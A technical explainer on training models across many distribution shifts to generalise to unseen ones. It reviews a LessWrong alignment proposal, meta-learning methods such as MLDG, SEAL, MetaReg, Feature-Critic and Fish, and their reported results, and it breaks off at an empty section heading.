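# Training on many distribution shifts to generalise to unseen ones

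## The proposal, and what counts as an unseen shift

Machine-learning models usually do worse on data that differ from their training data. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs of dogs, horses and houses may label new photographs almost perfectly. Its accuracy falls, often sharply, on pencil sketches of the same things, even though a child could name them all. Part of what the classifier learned was specific to photographs, such as the colour of an animal's coat or the grass that is often behind a horse.

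One proposed remedy is to train the model to carry over what it learns from one sort of data to another. The engineer trains the model on one sort, measures how well it does on another, adjusts it to improve that result, and repeats this over many pairs of datasets. The hope is that the model gets better at carrying over in general, and so copes with sorts of data that nobody had at training time. Researchers have tried versions of this on images, tables of numbers, languages, simulated environments and human preferences.

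Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution, which sets how often each pair of input and correct answer occurs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data people later use it on. When one task has several distributions, each is a *domain*. For example, photographs, sketches and cartoons are domains of the task of naming the object in a picture. A *spurious feature* predicts the answer in training but not everywhere, as grass does if most horses in the training pictures stand on it.

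*Domain generalisation* means training on several domains to do well on another from which no data were available. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) distinguishes it from related settings by which data the engineer can use. In domain adaptation, samples from the test domain are available during training. In test-time adaptation, they arrive only after training, without labels, and the model adjusts to them then. Methods with access to test-domain data have an advantage over those without it, so comparing the two kinds means little.

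The obvious baseline is *pooled training*: merge all the domains into one dataset and train in the ordinary way. (Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.) If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L(\theta; D_i)$ for its average error on domain $i$, pooled training on domains of equal size looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i L(\theta; D_i).$$

A model can make this sum low by fitting each domain separately, so the sum does not reward learning that transfers between domains.

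*Meta-learning* adds a second level. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, describe it as improving a learning algorithm over many episodes of learning, where ordinary training improves a model's predictions over many examples. Each episode has an *inner step*, in which the model learns from some data, and an *outer objective*, which scores the result on other data. Write $\omega$ for whatever the inner step takes as given, such as the starting weights, the learning rate or even the loss function. The problem is then

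$$\min_{\omega} \sum_i L^{\text{outer}}\big(\theta_i(\omega); D_i^{\text{held-out}}\big), \quad \theta_i(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} L^{\text{inner}}\big(\theta, \omega; D_i^{\text{train}}\big).$$

In standard meta-learning, both datasets of an episode come from the same task. An engineer who wants robustness to distribution shift draws them from different domains. For example, the inner step might train on photographs while the outer objective counts errors on sketches. MLDG, an algorithm for image recognition, uses this approach. Many domain-generalisation methods have no outer objective, as Hospedales and colleagues point out, so "domain generalisation" and "meta-learning" are not interchangeable terms.

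### A proposal on LessWrong

Aaron Bergman (2022), in *Half-baked alignment idea*, described a scheme of this shape for language models, in plain words and with more levels. He posted it on 19 June on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. The post was inspired by Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. One reason is that any good behaviour developers instil under safe conditions has to survive the move to dangerous ones. Bergman, whose experience of machine learning stopped at linear regression, claimed little for the idea and asked readers who could program to try it. In a shorter first draft, *Has there been any research or writing on whether we can train...*, he had guessed that it was not original.

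The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train a GPT-like model, one that predicts the next word of a text, on grade-school writing only, in a single language.
2. Test it on advanced writing in the same language, many times over, with no update between tests.
3. Feed back the average score as a reward, and only now let the parameters change in response to the tests.
4. Start again in another language: Mandarin, French, Korean, Arabic.

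Bergman hoped that after training on enough languages, the model would be better at generalising from simple human writing to complex human writing. Given simple Hindi, it would then predict advanced Hindi without having trained on any advanced Hindi. The shift from easy to hard is only his example, and the shift could instead be from fiction to non-fiction or from web text to print.

The second level treats all of that as one round of training. Another round would go from weak opponents to strong ones across many games, and another from pictures of common things ("car") to pictures of very specific ones (the interior of one model of Honda) across many classes of object. After these rounds, the system should be able to generalise from simple Python to advanced programming, even though its training contained no code before the simple Python. Further levels can go on top.

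A division of the parameters is supposed to set this apart from ordinary training with a delayed reward. Lessons in simple English change only the parameters for producing simple English. The score on advanced English changes only a separate set, which Bergman labels "meta level 1 generalization", and German later changes that same set again. The second level has a further set. He suggests that whenever the number of object-level parameters doubles, the number at the $n$th level above should grow by a factor of $2^{n+1}$, so fourfold at the first level and eightfold at the second, but he gives no argument for these figures. He also leaves open how a single score per language could determine how to change a large set of parameters, since thirty languages would supply just thirty numbers. Meta-learning algorithms that compute the gradient of the outer objective get much more information, because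 every episode gives them a direction of change for every parameter.

Bergman expected the system to lose some accuracy on text like its training text in exchange for applying its knowledge more widely. He added that a system can generalise from a piece of knowledge only if that knowledge is somewhere in its object-level training data. No system could write coherent Mandarin after training only on English, because English text holds no information about what Mandarin characters mean.

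The limit affects the Hindi example more than he allows. Advanced Hindi uses words that simple Hindi does not, and much of their meaning cannot be learned from the simple text. A model might learn from thirty other languages that harder writing has longer sentences, more subordinate clauses and rarer words, but it would still have to guess which rare words Hindi has. Some of the drop in performance from simple to advanced text would therefore remain even if the scheme worked perfectly.

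### Objections from readers

In the post's appendix, Bergman answers an unnamed reader of the draft who knew the field much better than he did. The reader asked whether the scheme was just training on the harder task, with one big update at the end instead of many small ones. Bergman thought not, because the parameters stay fixed from one test to the next. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, retains *Romeo and Juliet* in a sense, but only because training on the play changed its parameters.

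That account of the mechanics is fair, but the worry remains. Advanced text in every training language affects the model through the score, so advanced French is no longer unseen. Only the language the trainers left out entirely is a real test. Anyone who has advanced text in thirty languages could also simply train on it, so the scheme is worth using only if it beats pooled training on the same text.

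The reader also thought the scheme resembled curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy material first and hard material later. The reader added that this apparently does not work well for large language models. Bergman replied that a curriculum has no meta-level parameters. He is right that the two differ, since a curriculum ends by training directly on the hard material. The reader also suggested an experiment, which was more useful than the comparison: train on simple and advanced text in English, French and Mandarin but only on simple Hindi, then test on advanced Hindi. Alternatively, pretrain on all four languages, fine-tune (train further, on particular tasks) in the first three, and test those tasks in Hindi. The reader guessed that Hindi would improve a little, though less than the other languages, and that the gap would shrink as models grew. Bergman answered that this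 might depend on the relative sizes of his levels, but the reader's design has no levels. It is pooled training without one language's hard material, so it is the baseline the scheme needs. Researchers have run many experiments of roughly this form.

A commenter under the post went further and likened the idea to meta-learning, naming MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning, an algorithm that learns starting weights from which a model can pick up a new task in a few updates). The commenter said the idea "kicks the problem up a level". A model trained on a hundred distribution shifts has a training set of shifts, and the next shift may differ from those hundred as sketches differ from photographs. The model then again has to generalise to something unlike its training data. Bergman replied that MAML, as he read it, still optimises hard for a particular goal, whereas in his scheme the two levels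 work against each other like parts of a control system, and the upper one should make the model worse at its narrow task. He conceded that types of shift were an issue and said it might be milder at the upper level than at the lower, but that he had no idea.

His point about opposing levels doesn't answer the objection, because the upper level learns only from the shifts in its training set, whether or not the levels are opposed. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that they are opposed, since a model that understands a language better may well do better on both simple and advanced text. The part he conceded describes a failure that Hospedales and colleagues call meta-overfitting, in which what is learned through the outer objective on the training tasks does not carry over to new ones. They describe it as relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks. Thirty languages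 are few by machine learning standards, and the second level of the scheme has only text, games and images to learn from before the test on code.

### Three degrees of novelty

An experiment bears on the commenter's objection only if it tests on a shift that is new enough. Handwritten digits make differences in newness easy to see, because they can be rotated by any angle. Suppose a model trains on upright digits and on digits rotated by 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, with each angle as one domain.

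A *new example* is a 7 that was not in the training set, turned by 30 degrees. Ordinary test sets consist of new examples and involve no distribution shift.

A *new domain of a familiar kind* is a whole set of digits turned by 20 degrees, or by 75. No training digit had that angle. But angle is exactly what varied from one training domain to another, so the data held evidence of what rotation does to a digit and of the fact that it leaves the answer alone. (One would expect 75 degrees to be the harder of the two, as it lies outside the range.)

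Blurred digits are a *new kind of shift*. Every training digit was sharp, and training on five angles provides no evidence about blur. A model that handles every rotation perfectly may still fail on blurred digits, and if it succeeds, something other than practice with rotations has to explain why.

How novel a shift is depends on the training data as much as on the test. If the training set includes two domains with different amounts of blur, a third amount is a new domain of a familiar kind. Some shifts are hard to classify. A mirror image is a new kind of shift for this model, because no rotation produces one, yet it seems much closer to rotation than blur is. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) uses a different scale, which rises from new samples through distributions, domains, tasks and modalities to scopes. It is based on what changes, regardless of what the model trained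 on. A new task therefore ranks high, even though it may be quite familiar in kind to a model trained on two thousand tasks.

On these definitions, advanced Hindi after thirty other languages is a new domain of a familiar kind, because the model has already seen the step from simple to advanced writing. Advanced Python is harder to classify. Code could count as one more medium after text, games and images, but three examples are few for learning what a change of medium does, and a sceptic could fairly call code a new kind of shift. The shift on Yudkowsky's list, from safe conditions to truly dangerous ones, is harder still. Developers cannot rehearse it, so it is likely to be a new kind of shift for any model they train.

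### Earlier work

Bergman guessed correctly that others had had the idea before him. Hospedales and colleagues trace learning to learn to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed neural networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt published a book on the subject, *Learning to Learn*, in 1998. Thrun defines a system as learning to learn if its performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has worked on.

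Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) supplied a theory in which a learner faces an "environment", a set of related tasks with a probability distribution over them. The learner looks for a bias, meaning a restricted set of candidate solutions, that suits all the tasks. Baxter's example is handwritten character recognition, where preprocessing that removes small rotations helps with every character, so a system that discovers it while learning some characters can learn the rest more easily. He proved that a bias which works on sufficiently many training tasks will probably also work on new tasks from the same environment, and he called this meta-generalization. For features in a neural network, the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than $a + b/n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ reflects how hard a task is to learn once the right features are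 known, and $b$ reflects the complexity of the possible features. Baxter also described an experiment with Peter Bartlett in which they trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

Baxter's learner still gets labelled examples of each new task. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), the full version of a 2011 conference paper, removes that requirement. Its motivating example is a blood test. A machine records physical and chemical properties of each cell in a sample, and a pathologist then picks out the cells of one type, such as lymphocytes, by drawing boundaries on a series of scatter plots. The distribution of cells differs somewhat between patients, and the laboratory has expert labels for past patients but none for the new one.

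In the mathematical model, each patient, old or new, is drawn from a distribution over domains, $\mu$ (often called a meta-distribution), and each patient's cells are drawn from that patient's own distribution. The classifier takes two inputs, the cell to be classified and the full set of that patient's unlabelled cells, and uses the distribution of those cells to determine where the boundary should lie. Blanchard and colleagues report that, on synthetic data and in three real applications, this method did better than pooled training. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* places the method between domain adaptation and domain generalisation proper because it uses unlabelled data from the new patient. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) uses "domain generalisation" in the stricter sense, where the test data come from domains that are unavailable during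 training.

Baxter's and Blanchard's guarantees both assume that the new character or patient comes from the same distribution over tasks or domains as the old ones. If the laboratory buys a type of machine that processed none of its earlier samples, $\mu$ no longer describes the next patient, and the proofs do not apply.

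## How performance on held-out data becomes a training signal

Suppose an engineer has photographs, paintings and cartoons, and wants a classifier that also works on sketches. She can train it on two of the three domains and measure its error on the third. She can then calculate how each of the model's weights affected that error and adjust the weights to reduce it. She can also reward the model for a low error, use the error to train a penalty that guides later training, or compare several finished models and keep the one with the lowest error.

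### A gradient taken through a trial update

The gradient of a loss (a measure of error) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Ordinary training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2018) extended this to held-out domains with the algorithm MLDG. Each iteration has five steps.

1. Split the training domains at random into two groups, for example photographs and paintings in one and cartoons in the other.
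2. Compute the average loss on the first group, $F(\theta)$, and its gradient, $F'(\theta)$.
3. Take the inner step, which produces a trial copy of the weights, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha F'(\theta)$. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.
4. Compute the copy's average loss on the other group, $G(\theta')$.
5. Discard the copy, and move the original weights a small step against the gradient of

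$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha F'(\theta)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the held-out loss counts.

The next iteration draws a new split, so every training domain is sometimes trained on and sometimes held out. The final model is used on the new domain without further training. MAML, by contrast, needs a few examples of the new task, and domain generalisation provides none.

An approximation makes it clearer what the objective rewards. If the weights move by a small amount $d$, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the movement:

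$$G(\theta + d) \approx G(\theta) + G'(\theta)\cdot d.$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In MLDG the movement is the inner step, so $d = -\alpha F'(\theta)$, and the objective becomes

$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \beta\alpha\,\big(G'(\theta)\cdot F'(\theta)\big).$$

Without the last term, this is pooled training with a weight on the second group. The last term lowers the objective when the two gradients point in similar directions, that is, when a step that helps on photographs and paintings also helps on cartoons.

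For example, suppose a model has only two weights and training could reach either of two settings of them. At both settings $F = G = 1$, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. At the first setting, the gradients are $(3, 1)$ for $F$ and $(2, -1)$ for $G$. Their dot product is $6 - 1 = 5$, so the MLDG objective is $1 + 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$. At the second setting, the gradients are $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, their dot product is $-3 + 2 = -1$, and the objective is $2.1$. MLDG therefore favours the first setting, while pooled training favours neither because the losses add up to 2 at both. The two gradients of $G$ have the same length, so the objectives differ only because the gradients point in different directions.

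Agreement is useful because spurious features tend to produce disagreement. If horses stand on grass in the photographs but on blank paper in the cartoons, both domains push the model to rely on the shape of a horse, but only the photographs push it to rely on green backgrounds. If horses stand on grass in every training domain, the gradients agree about grass too, and the last term rewards relying on it. The method can only discourage features whose usefulness varied among the training domains, so it gives no protection against a new kind of shift that breaks a feature all of them shared.

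### What MLDG achieved in its first tests

The main test used PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures in seven categories and four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). Li and colleagues took AlexNet, an older image network pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, trained it further on three of the domains and tested it on the fourth, repeating this with each domain as the test. Pooled training averaged 67.24% accuracy and MLDG averaged 70.01%. More than half of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.08% to 58.96%.

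They also ran MLDG with $\alpha = 0$, which removes the inner step and leaves $F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta)$, so the network trains on the same pictures with no reward for agreement between gradients. It reached 67.93%. This result bears on a reader's question about *Half-baked alignment idea*, which was whether rewarding good performance on harder material is just training on that material. The two differ in MLDG, since training on the "held-out" pictures without the inner step gained 0.69 points over the pooled baseline, and the inner step added another 2.08.

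Those two points may not be reliable. The PACS figures came without any measure of variation between runs, and a later team got 68.7% from pooled training on the same pictures, which halves the advantage. When other researchers retested MLDG on seven image datasets under a common protocol, it did no better than pooled training. The ablation (a run with one component removed) does show that the inner step makes the procedure different from pooled training, but it is weak evidence that the difference is useful.

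MLDG also works where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In cart-pole, a standard exercise, the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns a point for each time step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. Li and colleagues made nine versions with different pole lengths, trained on six and tested on the other three. The average score was 165.34 for MLDG, 97.39 for training on all six lengths pooled together, and 133.74 for training on a single length picked at random. The pooled scores had a spread of 73.49 over ten repetitions, against 3.38 for MLDG, so pooled training must have gone well in some repetitions and very badly in others, and much of the gap between the two methods reflects this instability.

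When the mass of the cart also varied, pooled training was steadier and the gap was smaller, with 144.21 against 170.81 and spreads of about ten points each. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, both methods failed in 5% of games on hills of unseen heights, but MLDG took about 126 steps to succeed where pooled training took 141. All these tests used new domains of a familiar kind, since the program had already trained with several other pole lengths and hills.

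Two variants of the algorithm cast some doubt on the explanation in terms of gradients. MLDG-GC divides the product of the gradients by their lengths, so it rewards only similar direction. If similar direction were what mattered, this version should have done at least as well as the original. It scored 68.43% on PACS, and in cart-pole with varying pole lengths it scored 129.56, well below the original. MLDG-GN penalises a large held-out gradient after the inner step. It had the best score in the same cart-pole test, 175.25, but was close to pooled training on PACS and failed every game of mountain car. These results may partly reflect noise or poor tuning, but the benefit of MLDG, where there was one, may depend on more than the direction of the gradients.

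### One reward per episode

The only training signal in the LessWrong scheme is one average score per language, so thirty languages give thirty scores. The scheme does not compute a gradient through the trial update.

Suppose a model has a million weights. Nudging all of them in a random direction and measuring how the score changes gives the slope of the score in that direction only. Thirty measurements in unrelated directions give thirty slopes out of a million, which on average capture 0.003% of the squared length of the gradient. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, gives all million slopes at once, usually with a few times as much computation as a single measurement.

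Thirty raw scores are a worse training signal than thirty slopes because each score comes from a different language. If the model scores lower on Korean than on French, its last parameter update may have made it worse, or Korean may just be harder for it. The trainer can tell which only by comparing at least two attempts at the same language.

Rewards are still useful when no gradient is available. This happens when the model chooses a piece of text or a list of settings, because these choices can't be varied continuously. SEAL, the system introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), uses rewards in this way to train a language model that writes its own training material.

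1. Give the model a passage, or a few worked examples of a puzzle.
2. Have it write a *self-edit*, which is either new training text or a choice of training settings.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the self-edit. This is the inner step.
4. Test the copy on questions about the passage, or on a new instance of the puzzle.
5. Reward the self-edit with 1 if the update helped and 0 if it did not, and train the original model to write more self-edits like the successful ones.

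In the experiment with passages, Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. Its self-edits were lists of things that follow from the passage, and it then had to answer questions without seeing the passage. For each of 50 passages, they had the model write five self-edits, tried each one three times to reduce the effect of chance, and kept the best. Unlike one score per language, this lets them compare different self-edits for the same passage.

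Two rounds of this reward training raised accuracy on new passages. The original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly, and fine-tuning it on the passage itself gave 33.5%. Fine-tuning on self-edits gave 39.7% before the reward training and 47.0% after it. Fine-tuning on text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. In a harder test, the model had to learn 200 passages at once, although the reward training had used only one at a time. SEAL scored 43.8%, against 41.0% for self-edits from a model without the reward training. Reward training still helped, but its benefit shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8.

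The result of the puzzle experiment is less impressive than it looks. The experiment tested a one-billion-parameter model on ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. In each self-edit, the model chose settings such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. After reward training on 11 puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits for eight other puzzles led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. But the experiment was restricted to puzzles that the small model could solve with good settings, and one hand-chosen set of settings solved all eight. The model could therefore have reached its score by finding one decent configuration and repeating it, without learning to choose settings to suit each new puzzle.

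SEAL works with so few rewards because each one is used to select a whole text to train on. Once the trainers know which of five self-edits was best, ordinary fine-tuning on that text changes many parameters. The model can also write reasonable self-edits from the start, so it only has to shift towards its better ones, whereas Bergman's parameters for generalisation have no such starting point.

However, this reward is slow to compute. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves fine-tuning and testing a model. A typical reward in language-model training needs only one pass through a model or a simple check of the answer. One round with 50 passages requires 750 trial updates and takes about six hours on two H100s, which are expensive processors. Zweiger and colleagues also found that when the model applied one self-edit after another, it gradually did worse on earlier passages.

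SEAL provides more evidence about how held-out performance can serve as a training signal than about robustness to distribution shift. The reward is based on questions about the passage the model has just studied, so it measures how well the model learned that passage. The new passages came from the same dataset as the training passages. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with a newer model, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but that in both projects the model chooses only the data and settings for a fixed update procedure.

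### A penalty with its own parameters

The closest thing in the research literature to Bergman's separate parameters for generalisation is a learned *regulariser*. A regulariser is a term that engineers add to the loss to discourage some solutions, usually ones with large weights, and normally they pick its form by hand. Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *MetaReg*, trained one on held-out domains instead. Their penalty is

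$$R_\phi(\theta) = \sum_i \phi_i\,|\theta_i|,$$

with one coefficient $\phi_i$ for each weight $\theta_i$ it covers. A positive coefficient pushes its weight towards zero and a negative one lets it grow.

To train the coefficients, the algorithm picks two training domains, say paintings and cartoons. It copies a network that has trained on paintings and trains the copy for several more steps on paintings, with the penalty added to the loss. It then measures the copy's loss on cartoons, without the penalty, and adjusts the coefficients using the gradient of that loss, backpropagated through those steps. After repeating this for many pairs, the engineer freezes the coefficients and trains a fresh network on all the domains with the learned penalty.

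The division of labour is close to Bergman's. The coefficients respond only to performance on the other domain, and the network's weights respond to the data at hand. The penalty can also make the network fit its training domain less closely so that it does better elsewhere, which is the kind of opposition between levels Bergman had in mind. But he wanted the upper level to grow faster than the lower one, whereas in MetaReg the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of weights they cover. Balaji and colleagues limited that number by covering only the last layers of the network, because tracing gradients through updates of a whole deep network takes a lot of computation. They also objected to MLDG for this reason.

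On PACS, the learned penalty raised average accuracy from 69.28% to 72.62% for AlexNet, from 79.9% to 81.7% for ResNet-18, and from 82.6% to 83.6% for ResNet-50, so the gain shrank as the baseline improved. On Amazon product reviews, where the task was to tell good reviews from bad ones in an unseen product category, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.2%. Learning the coefficients helped more than using an ordinary penalty. With paintings as the test domain, ResNet-18 reached 79.9% with no penalty, 79.7% with the same penalty on every weight, and 83.7% with the learned coefficients. Coefficients trained on a tenth of the data still gave 82.86%.

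Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) thought one coefficient per weight was wasteful and prone to overfitting. In *Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation*, they compute the penalty with a small second network, the critic, which takes the features the main network extracts from a batch of pictures and produces a single number to add to the loss. To train the critic, the algorithm makes two trial updates of the main network from the same starting point, one with the critic's number in the loss and one without. It tests both on held-out domains and adjusts the critic so that the update that used its number performs better. Both updates are tested on the same pictures, so the comparison isn't skewed by some domains being harder than others.

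Li and colleagues (2019) also explained a discrepancy between the published figures. MetaReg had more training data because it used PACS pictures that MLDG had set aside for validation. The table gives AlexNet's average accuracy under each arrangement. The MLDG figure and MetaReg's 72.6 are the results reported in the original papers.

| Method | Training pictures only | Training and validation pictures |
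|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 68.7% | 69.1% |
| MLDG | 70.0% | not tested |
| MetaReg | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Feature-Critic | 70.4% | 72.1% |

With equal data, the three methods score within half a point of one another and one to two points above pooled training. This suggests that giving generalisation its own parameters makes little difference.

"Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalization" also reports a harder test. It trains a feature extractor on six image datasets, including traffic signs, pedestrians and handwritten characters, and uses its features to classify images from four others: aircraft, textures, flowers and human actions. Both the categories and the look of the pictures were new. A simple classifier on these features averaged 42.29% accuracy with the critic, 40.27% with pooled training on the six datasets, and 38.71% with plain ImageNet features, although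 the ImageNet features were best for textures. This is closer to a new kind of shift than anything in PACS, but the classifier was trained on labelled pictures from each new dataset, so the test does not measure performance without such labels.

The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) points out that nothing in this approach prevents the critic's gradient from conflicting with the gradient of the ordinary loss. Such a conflict could reduce the main network's accuracy.

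### Choosing among finished models

The simplest way to use a held-out domain is *leave-one-domain-out* selection, which chooses between configurations without changing how the models are trained. Suppose an engineer has three training domains and twenty candidate configurations, which may differ in learning rate, network or algorithm. For each configuration, she trains three models, leaving out a different domain each time, and scores each model on the omitted domain. She then picks the configuration with the best average score and trains it once more on all three domains.

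Selecting a model by its performance on a held-out domain is easy to confuse with the way researchers report results on PACS, where they also hold out each domain in turn. In those results, the held-out domain is the final test and must not influence any choice, so the engineer has to hold out one of the remaining domains as well to select a model. Many experiments use a less demanding method and select models on spare pictures from the training domains. Li and colleagues (2018) chose their MLDG models this way. These pictures are new examples from the same domains, so a configuration that relies heavily on spurious features can score highest.

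Leave-one-domain-out selection needs no gradients and works with any training method, including pooled training, but it extracts very little information from each score. Picking one configuration out of twenty gives less than five bits, and in the example this takes 60 training runs, plus one for the final model. The chosen configuration is also the one that works best when training on two domains, but the final model trains on three.

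The selected configuration's score is also biased upward. If twenty configurations are equally good and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be 1.9 points above the true value. That is about the size of the improvements in the table above, so the score used to select a configuration cannot also serve as an estimate of its accuracy on a new domain.

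### Cheaper approximations

MLDG takes more computation than pooled training, mainly because of the inner step. The held-out loss depends on $\theta - \alpha F'(\theta)$, which contains a gradient, so the gradient of that loss involves second derivatives. A model with a million weights has a trillion of these. Software can avoid computing them all explicitly, but every iteration still needs extra passes through the network and more memory.

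Reptile, a simplified relative of MAML, does not need second derivatives. It takes several ordinary training steps on one task with a copy of the weights, then moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) adapted this idea to domains in an algorithm called Fish. The copy takes one step on each training domain, in random order, and the original weights then move part of the way towards it.

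It is not obvious why this should reward agreement between domains, since the program never compares their gradients. The explanation lies in the order of the steps. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients on two domains at the starting weights, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the corresponding tables of second derivatives. If the copy steps on domain 1 first, it has moved by $-\alpha g_1$ when it reaches domain 2, and the gradient it finds there is about $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$. In the opposite order, the later gradient is about $g_1 - \alpha H_1 g_2$. The average movement over both orders is

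$$-\alpha\,(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2).$$

The first part is pooled training. The second bracket is the gradient of $g_1 \cdot g_2$, so the copy drifts towards weights where the two gradients agree, even though the program computes only ordinary gradients. In Reptile, all the steps use data from the same task, so the drift favours agreement within that task. Fish changes domain at each step, which favours agreement across domains instead. The last term of MLDG's expansion has nearly the same effect, and *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) accordingly treats Fish and MLDG as conceptually similar.

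Shi and colleagues tested Fish on an artificial task of telling squares from ovals. Each training domain had its own pair of colours, one for each shape, so colour predicted shape perfectly within that domain, but it predicted nothing in the test. With ten training domains, Fish classified every test picture correctly, while pooled training did no better than chance. When the experimenters shuffled the pictures so that each step mixed all the domains, Fish's accuracy also fell to chance. Like the $\alpha = 0$ run of MLDG, this control shows what the method's advantage depends on, in this case information about which domain each picture came from. Fish ran about ten times faster than a program that computed the agreement term directly.

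The same experiment suggests that a special algorithm may add little when there are many training shifts. Pooled training, which simply merges the data from all domains, did no better than guessing with up to 20 domains but reached 95% accuracy with 40 or more, presumably because shape was then easier to learn than 80 or more colours.

Results on realistic data are consistent with this. On medical images from a hospital that was not in the training set, Fish scored 74.7%, compared with 70.3% for pooled training. On photographs of wild animals from 324 camera locations, it scored 22.0 and pooled training 31.0, on a measure that counts all species equally. On product reviews from 7,676 reviewers, it was half a point behind pooled training. Shi and colleagues attribute these two lower scores to the large number of domains and call this a common weakness of such methods. Over seven standard image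 datasets, Fish averaged 67.1% and pooled training 67.0%. Li and colleagues (2019) adapted Reptile itself to use several domains and got 68.9% on PACS, 0.2 points more than their pooled baseline.

### Data in the outer objective are no longer held out

Once a domain's score affects training, the domain is training data. In MLDG, the cartoons used as the test in one iteration are used as training pictures in another, and even as the test they change every weight through the gradient. A low final value of $G$ means that the model does well on domains whose labels it has used thousands of times. To find out how the model does on a new domain, the engineer needs one that played no part in the inner step, the outer objective or the choice of configuration. A dataset with only four domains, such as PACS, leaves few for each purpose.

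The training signal can also vanish while the network still makes errors on new domains. When a network fits all its training domains, $F$ and $G$ are both close to zero and so are their gradients, so the agreement term has almost no effect. Something similar happened when Li and colleagues (2019) trained Feature-Critic on digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, with one angle held out for the final test. The classification loss on the training angles fell to zero. The critic at first worsened performance on the angles held out during training, then improved it, and eventually had no effect. Accuracy on the final test was above 99% when the test angle came from the middle of the range, but about 90% when it was 0 or 75 degrees, which lie outside the range of the remaining angles. The network therefore still made errors at those two angles, but the training angles no longer produced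 any errors it could learn from.

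## When training on many shifts should help

As the horses-on-grass example showed, MLDG can't discourage reliance on a feature that predicted the answer in every training domain. Pooled training has the same limit, and a problem with three features shows why.

### Three features and two training domains

The label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and so is each of the three features. Feature 1 always equals $y$. Feature 2 equals $y$ in domain A and $-y$ in domain B. Feature 3 equals $y$ in both domains. The model's prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the features.

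Write $s$ for the list of signs that records whether each feature agrees with the label. In A it is $(1, 1, 1)$ and in B it is $(1, -1, 1)$. The model is right whenever $w \cdot s$ is positive, and its loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w \cdot s)^2,$$

which is zero when $w \cdot s = 1$.

Pooled training starts from weights $(0, 0, 0)$, where the gradient is $-(1, 1, 1)$ on A and $-(1, -1, 1)$ on B, so the average is $-(1, 0, 1)$. A step of size 0.1 gives the weights $(0.1, 0, 0.1)$, and the next gives $(0.18, 0, 0.18)$. The weights on features 1 and 3 grow together until training reaches $(½, 0, ½)$, where the loss is zero on both domains.

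MLDG also rewards agreement between the gradients of different domains. At the start, the dot product of the two gradients is $1 - 1 + 1$, where features 1 and 3 each add 1 and feature 2 subtracts 1. With A in the inner step, B held out, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the first update moves the weights in the direction $(1.81, 0.01, 1.81)$. Features 1 and 3 have identical values in every training example, so an algorithm that starts them with equal weights and treats all features alike keeps those weights equal. MLDG therefore also ends at $(½, 0, ½)$. It has no advantage here over pooled training, which already gives feature 2 zero weight.

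In a domain C where feature 3 equals $-y$, the trained model's $w \cdot s$ is $½ - ½ = 0$, so its output is 0 on every example, whatever the label. Feature 1 alone would have given the right answer every time. Zero loss on A and B requires $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 + w_3 = 1$. If the engineer adds C to the training domains, zero loss also requires $w_1 - w_3 = 1$, and the only solution is $(1, 0, 0)$.

The repair needed a training domain in which feature 3 failed. If a feature 4 equals $y$ in A, B and C, the same problem arises with features 1 and 4. This is the simplest case of the LessWrong commenter's objection that the problem moves up a level.

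The failure is this severe because there is only one reliable feature and one unreliable one. Suppose instead that $k$ features equal the label throughout training. If the weights start at zero, each feature gets a weight of $1/k$, and if $j$ of them flip in a new domain, $w \cdot s$ falls to $1 - 2j/k$. With ten features and two flips, it is 0.6, and the model is still right. A model can therefore stay accurate under a new kind of shift if it relies on many features and most of them still match the label, but training on other shifts doesn't guarantee that.

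### More domains or more examples

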